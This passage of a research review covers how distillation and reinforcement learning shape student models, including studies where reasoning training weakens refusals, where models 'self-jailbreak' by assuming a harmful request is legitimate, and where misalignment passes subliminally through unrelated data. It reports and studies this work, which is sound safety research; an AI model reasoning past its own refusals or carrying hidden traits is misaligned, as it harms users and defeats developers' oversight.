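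Even after eight passes through the training data, the smallest student still wrote too much, averaging 29,900 tokens per AIME answer. In one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the length limit. On the same problem, the 14-billion-parameter student checked each candidate, confirmed the result another way and answered.

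To find the cause, Ren and colleagues measured the probability that each student gives to the tokens in 11 long training traces. The larger student gave a higher probability to 89.2% of the tokens. Its biggest advantages were often at words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the reasoning reaches a conclusion or changes direction. The smaller student predicted the calculations fairly well but was worse at predicting when the teacher would stop and reconsider. Eleven traces are a small sample, though the pattern fits the looping. More data and a base model specialized in mathematics may overcome part of this weakness, as they seem to have for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student.

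### Whose solutions, and how many of them?

Comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning often use different amounts of training text for the two methods. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn from eight attempts at each problem, while an SFT student learns from one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, varied both the number of solutions and their source. Their main student model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 17,391 mathematics problems from the public DAPO dataset.

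They first trained a copy of the student by reinforcement learning. Then they collected one correct solution per problem from that copy and, separately, from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. They used each set for SFT on the original student, and also tried mixtures. All of these students did about equally well in mathematics. The table gives their average on twelve tests in other areas, their score on MMLU-Pro alone, and the average without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, calculated from the published scores:

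| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All twelve tests | MMLU-Pro | The ten other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 9.2% | 37.5% |
| SFT, stronger model's solutions | 34.9% | 1.1% | 41.7% |
| SFT, the trained copy's solutions | 38.7% | 19.4% | 43.2% |
| SFT, 70% copy and 30% stronger model | 40.1% | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8% | 45.7% | 44.7% |

On the twelve-test average, training on the stronger model's solutions hardly carried over. Training on the copy's solutions did better, presumably because they were closer to the student's own writing, and the 70/30 mixture did better still.

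Hou and colleagues then increased the number of solutions, to about 138,000 in the largest sets, to match what the model had seen during reinforcement learning. SFT on the copy's solutions now reached 43.7%, compared with 43.8% for reinforcement learning, and a mixture with 10% from the stronger model reached 44.4%. But 138,000 solutions from the stronger model alone gave only 36.7%. The standard errors of about 0.4 points cover only the choice of test questions, and the team trained each student once, so the best mixture's lead could easily be chance.

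About 98,600 of the 138,000 solutions end in a wrong answer, because reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts. These wrong solutions did no visible harm. When Hou and colleagues replaced around 10,000 of them with correct solutions from the copy, the average was 43.4%. Two language models judged the reasoning in most of the wrong solutions to be largely correct, which fits the earlier evidence that student models can learn from solutions that contain small mistakes.

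The student also sees more methods when it trains on more solutions. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution and found 138, from factoring to graph theory, many of them rare. The copy's set covered 101 methods often enough to count with one solution per problem, and 132 with eight. For the same amount of computing, repeating fewer solutions more often made transfer worse. This seems to conflict with the result that repeating long traces helps. The copy's solutions may be easy enough for the student to learn in one pass, so repeating them adds little, but neither team tested this.

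The best data came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so a developer would have to run reinforcement learning first to make SFT work this well. That limits the result's practical use, but it still helps explain how the methods differ. A student trained with the ordinary SFT loss can transfer well if the training text resembles its own output, so the loss itself does not cause SFT's poor transfer.

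### A score below guessing

The 1.1% on MMLU-Pro probably comes from answers written in a form that the grader could not parse. Most questions on this test have ten options, so a student that had forgotten everything and guessed at random would still score about 10%. Scoring 1.1% with readable answers would require consistently choosing wrong options, which is much less likely.

The base model's score is further evidence of this. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training when Hou and colleagues tested it, but 34.8% when Ren and colleagues used a prompt that asked for the letter in a box. The two teams used different samples of questions and different settings, but those would hardly explain a 26-point gap. The SFT student's scores on other multiple-choice tests also changed far less. It lost between one and five points on six of them, falling from 42.1% to 37.8% on ARC, a set of school science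 questions. On GPQA it rose from 22.7% to 27.3%, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, it stayed at about 77%.

Without the two MMLU-Pro tests, the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT on the stronger model's solutions shrinks from almost nine points to three. The 70/30 mixture, with only one solution per problem, comes within 0.2 points of reinforcement learning. The MMLU-Pro results may also explain much of the gap that remained at 138,000 solutions, since that average includes them.

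Some of the gain from reinforcement learning probably comes from answer format too. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU-Pro score from 9.2% to 45.7%, but a better prompt alone might have produced most of that rise. Answering in the requested form is a useful ability, and users would notice if a student model lost it. That loss is much easier to repair than a loss of knowledge, but an average over twelve tests doesn't separate the two.

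### What remains of the original claim

Eight passes over long mathematics traces improved Qwen3-14B in science, programming and instruction following, none of which were in the data, so "SFT memorizes" is wrong as a general rule. The claim holds better for a narrow task without long reasoning, the conditions in which researchers first tested it. Poor solutions, short training or a weak base model can also limit a student's improvement to problems like those it trained on, or prevent it altogether.

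It is also unclear whether SFT or reinforcement learning gives higher scores. Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on their own problems with the same number of updates as SFT. The SFT student scored 66.0% on AIME and the GRPO student 19.7%. Yet Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with reinforcement learning on the same base model, slightly ahead of their SFT student's 52.0%. The two teams' reinforcement learning results were thus 36 points apart. Ren and colleagues did not match the total computing power of the two methods and do not present their comparison as a general ranking. In both studies, SFT also benefited from a teacher that could already reason at length.

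Reinforcement learning tends to leave a model's other behavior unchanged because the model learns from its own text. It also in effect filters out problems that are far too easy or too hard. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that process images and text, attributes part of reinforcement learning's better generalization to this filtering. If so, developers can get some of the same benefit by choosing SFT problems of moderate difficulty.

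### Why SFT usually comes first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model already produces. With eight attempts at each problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has no correct solution to learn from on 92% of the problems. If SFT first raises its success rate to 30%, that share falls to 6%. SFT also gives the student a target for every token. The pass@k evidence also suggests that distillation lets the student solve new problems and reinforcement learning makes it more reliable on them.

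Some base models need SFT before reinforcement learning can work. When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to their Llama base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer. Stronger base models may not need SFT first. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's base model by reinforcement learning alone, and DeepSeek has done the same with its own base model.

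Too much SFT can also make reinforcement learning ineffective. Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had been through excessive SFT on the card game, and the model kept applying the old rule. A model that has become almost certain of one way to answer rarely tries another, so there is little new to reward. The student with the highest score after SFT is therefore not always the best one to train with reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kang and colleagues as evidence that SFT scores can be a poor guide to results after reinforcement learning. Yu, Guo and colleagues describe several ways to change the SFT loss so that the student keeps some probability on alternatives to the teacher's wording.

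Other methods in their survey combine the two kinds of training instead of running one after the other. Some add the SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss and shift the weight from the first to the second as training goes on. Others choose what to train on for each problem, using a teacher's solution if all of the student's attempts fail and the student's own attempts if some succeed. TRAPO splits a single solution, so that the student learns the opening from an expert by SFT and then completes the rest itself under reinforcement learning.

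## What else does the student take over from the data?

Training on long mathematics traces can make a student much more willing to help with harmful requests, even though the traces contain nothing harmful. It can also make the student write longer answers than needed. A teacher can pass on traits through text that never mentions them, but apparently only to a student with the same or closely related starting weights. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to pass on traits this way to a Llama or Mistral model. The evidence on whether the student becomes overconfident is mixed and comes from outside mathematics.

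### Helping with harmful requests

Eight passes over long mathematics traces improved Qwen3-14B in science and programming, but Ren and colleagues found that the same training weakened its refusals. They gave the student the 300 harmful requests in a test called HEx-PHI and counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4.1 gave it the worst score, a 5. They also searched the answers for phrases that excuse the request, such as "for educational purposes":

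| Training data | Harmful requests fulfilled | Answers with an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Mathematics, long traces | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The two training sets have the same problems and final write-ups, so the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the increase. The student fulfilled 101 more requests than before training when the data included the reasoning, and ten more, which could be chance, when it didn't. Two other base models showed the same pattern. A general increase in helpfulness doesn't explain the result, because the student trained without the reasoning got better ratings on everyday requests.

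Before training, the model often gave a short refusal. Afterward, it tended to open with a warning, reason that the request might be innocent, and then give harmful details with caveats. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on long traces teaches the student to keep looking for ways past obstacles, including its own refusals.

Their evidence for this cause is only suggestive. Across saved versions of the student, the share of answers with excuses correlated at 0.98 with the share of harmful answers, but two things that both grow during training will often correlate. The student trained without the reasoning also fits the explanation poorly, since its excuses became five times as common while its compliance hardly rose. An excuse may do little harm without a long stretch of reasoning around it, or the phrase search may also have picked up harmless disclaimers.

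In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested the cause more directly. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, and they found that a reasoning model's own reasoning has a similar effect. One model, asked how to steal credit card data from a shop, assumed that the user was a security professional testing defenses, and then helped. On 313 harmful requests, the starting models complied less than 5% of the time and their reasoning versions 60% to 95%. These rates are not comparable with those of Ren and colleagues, because Yong and Bach set the threshold for a harmful answer at 2 on a five-point scale.

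The excuses did not come from the training text. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 science and puzzle examples used to train s1.1, a successor to s1, and found none of the excuses' usual phrases, such as "maybe the user". The models could also still recognize harmful requests, labeling 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when asked.

To test whether the excuses matter, Yong and Bach stopped s1.1-7B when it wrote one and had it replace that sentence with one that contained no excuse. The original sentences shifted the model's internal activity toward compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the replacements had almost no effect. Shifting the activity back toward "harmful" after an excuse brought back refusals. This is fairly good evidence that self-persuasion contributes, but it appeared in only 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, so something else must explain the rest. *Refusal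 Falls off a Cliff* (2025) points to a small group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that suppress refusal. Disabling them made the models refuse more often. The two explanations may describe the same failure at different levels.

The problem also occurs with reinforcement learning. Yong and Bach's models include the one that Huan and colleagues trained this way on mathematics alone.

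### When refusals survive, and how to restore them

The loss of refusals does not happen in every model. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned several models on 10,000 reasoning traces covering mathematics, code and other problems. Harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B version. They count a model as affected only if its safety falls while its reasoning holds up. The 14B version and small models from Google and Mistral did not meet this definition. Qwen2.5-3B trained on MetaMathQA did not meet it either, but that was because its reasoning got worse, so this result doesn't show whether short solutions like those in MetaMathQA weaken refusals.

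Thinking at length before an answer seems to cause only part of the harm. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, using the same weights. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes, but only by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, and the smallest rise could be due to chance. Qwen's released models have had much more varied training than a student model fine-tuned on mathematics solutions.

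A small amount of safety data can restore most refusals. Yong and Bach added 50 worked examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1-7B. The resulting model refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as the original on science and mathematics. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying somewhere in the reasoning.

Adding safety training afterward can reduce the student's reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compares several methods on DeepSeek's 8B student, which starts with an average reasoning score of 67.7%. Three earlier methods lowered the score to between 62.9% and 64.5%. Training on safety answers that the student wrote itself kept it at 67.6%, but the rate of harmful answers was 19.1%, compared with 13.6% for the safest of the three. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning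 Models* (2026) also attributes the loss of reasoning to safety data that doesn't match the model's own style, and has the model rewrite the data before training. This fits the earlier finding that students learn mathematics better from solutions in familiar wording.

Other remedies use few or no safety examples. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty during reasoning training whenever the student's internal activity moved away from refusal, which restored safety in both affected Qwen models. Latif and colleagues made a 3B reasoning model safer with 30 training prompts. In their study, the same Claude model graded the answers in training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may be specific to that grader.

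### Traits hidden in the text

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the sequences, and trained a control student on numbers from a teacher given no favorite animal.

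The students often named the teacher's favorite animal after training, as in the original experiment. The effect was stronger with politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so reading or filtering the data would not have revealed the bias.

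Cloud and colleagues also passed on traits, including a tendency to give harmful answers, through computer code and chains of reasoning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for mathematics in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad medical or sports answers until 83.3% of its answers in those areas were misaligned, meaning coherent but unsafe, false or unhelpful. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on this model's solutions to MATH problems, and the copy's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 25.6%.

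The student picked up less of the trait from mathematics than from ordinary text. It reached 25.6% after training on the teacher's solutions to 7,500 MATH problems, but 57.6% after training on the teacher's answers to 1,200 general prompts. Some of the rise to 25.6% could come from fine-tuning on mathematics, which can weaken safety whoever wrote the solutions. But a well-behaved teacher's MATH solutions made misaligned students safer, so the teacher matters too.

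The student can pick up a teacher's misalignment through text the teacher did not write. In another test, the student was trained to match the misaligned teacher's probabilities for each token in MATH's human-written solutions. It then gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

### Why GPT-4 is an unlikely source

In all of these experiments, the teacher and student started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this limit for a teacher that had learned a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. The letter-counting score of a student from the same Qwen model rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could learn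 the task from direct examples.

One proposed explanation is that the teacher's trait is a small, constant shift in its internal activity, which slightly changes every token it writes. A student with the same weights imitates those tokens best by making the same shift. In a different model, that shift would represent something else. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account and finds that the signal in number sequences still transfers, but more weakly, between two variants of one 7B model.

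A Llama or Mistral student could therefore pick up anything visible in GPT-4's solutions, such as style or a repeated mistake, but probably not a hidden preference. A hidden preference is more likely to pass to the student when a developer uses a model's own output to train another copy, as in the later stages of ToRA, or trains a base model on the output of its own instruction-trained version. Larger and smaller members of one family, such as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, have different weights, and none of these experiments tested such a pair.

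Even between copies of the same model, the effect is easily lost. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained a small set of weights added to the student (LoRA), not when they trained all the student's weights. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in 12.9% without that instruction. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, and van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost none in Mistral's Ministral-8B. Askin and colleagues did pass misalignment to a Llama 3.1 student, so the kind of trait matters too. They also used LoRA, so their result may not hold when all the student's weights are trained.

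### Does the student become overconfident?

There is good reason to expect the student to take over the teacher's confidence. A teacher writes "the answer is 42" after a derivation that it can carry out, and SFT trains the student to write the same sentence just as firmly, whether or not the student could have found the answer. Answer filtering makes this worse because it removes solutions that end in "I could not solve this", which have no correct answer. The result might resemble the models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT, which stated wrong facts in ChatGPT's assured tone.

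*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that in on-policy distillation where the teacher can see the correct solution, the teacher's confidence reflects information that the student will not have on a test. The paper proposes keeping the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but replacing its stated confidence with a target based on the student's performance. For example, a student that solves a type of problem 20% of the time should learn to report 20% confidence, even if the teacher is 95% sure.

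*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) finds that a student trained on a model's stated confidence in its trivia answers keeps almost all of that model's overconfidence. The student was a copy of the model that supplied the data, so the experiment shows that overconfidence can pass from teacher to student, but it doesn't show whether a student becomes overconfident because its teacher knows more.

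Two other results go against a general rule. Busbridge and colleagues found that students of small teachers were overconfident and that students of larger teachers were less so, although these students learned from full probabilities in pre-training. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a student that learned from a teacher's medical reasoning became better calibrated, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy falling from 9.6 points to 3.4.

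None of these experiments shows whether training on GPT-4's mathematics solutions makes a student overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise says it is largely untested whether calibration transfers to smaller students that act as agents. A direct test would ask a mathematics student before and after training how likely its answer is to be right, and compare its responses on problems it could already solve with those on problems it could not.

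### Errors in the steps

The medical study also shows why a student's errors need not come from its teacher. Training raised the student's accuracy on 1,273 exam questions from 72.9% to 76.3%, but it also made mistakes in the student's written reasoning more common. The teacher's reasoning had an error rate of only 17.3%, and training on a weaker teacher increased the student's errors by about half as much as training on this one. If the student were copying mistakes, the better teacher should have added fewer. More likely, the student was attempting detailed reasoning that it could not carry out reliably. Language models did most of the error checking, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

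The same thing could happen in mathematics. Experiments that trained students on wrong solutions have measured the effect on scores, but not whether a student repeats its teacher's particular mistakes. A student could score well and still copy, say, its teacher's habit of dividing by an expression that might be zero.

### Needless length

Length is easier to measure, and Ren and colleagues did so with the mathematics data from their safety test. These are Qwen3-14B's average response lengths in tokens, including any reasoning before the answer:

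| Test | Before training | Reasoning removed | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1,100 | 815 | 5,300 |
| AlpacaEval (everyday requests) | 495 | 639 | 3,300 |

On MATH500, the student trained on long reasoning traces wrote longer answers and scored 95.1%, compared with 82.4% for the student trained without the reasoning. But on everyday requests, the student trained on long traces wrote about five times as much and got lower ratings.

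Smaller students handle the length worse. When asked how to learn badminton, a 1.7B student trained on the same traces kept restarting its explanation, digressed to equipment and playing surfaces, and mixed in the tennis terms "deuce" and "advantage". The 14B student gave a fairly short, organized answer with one minor mistake.
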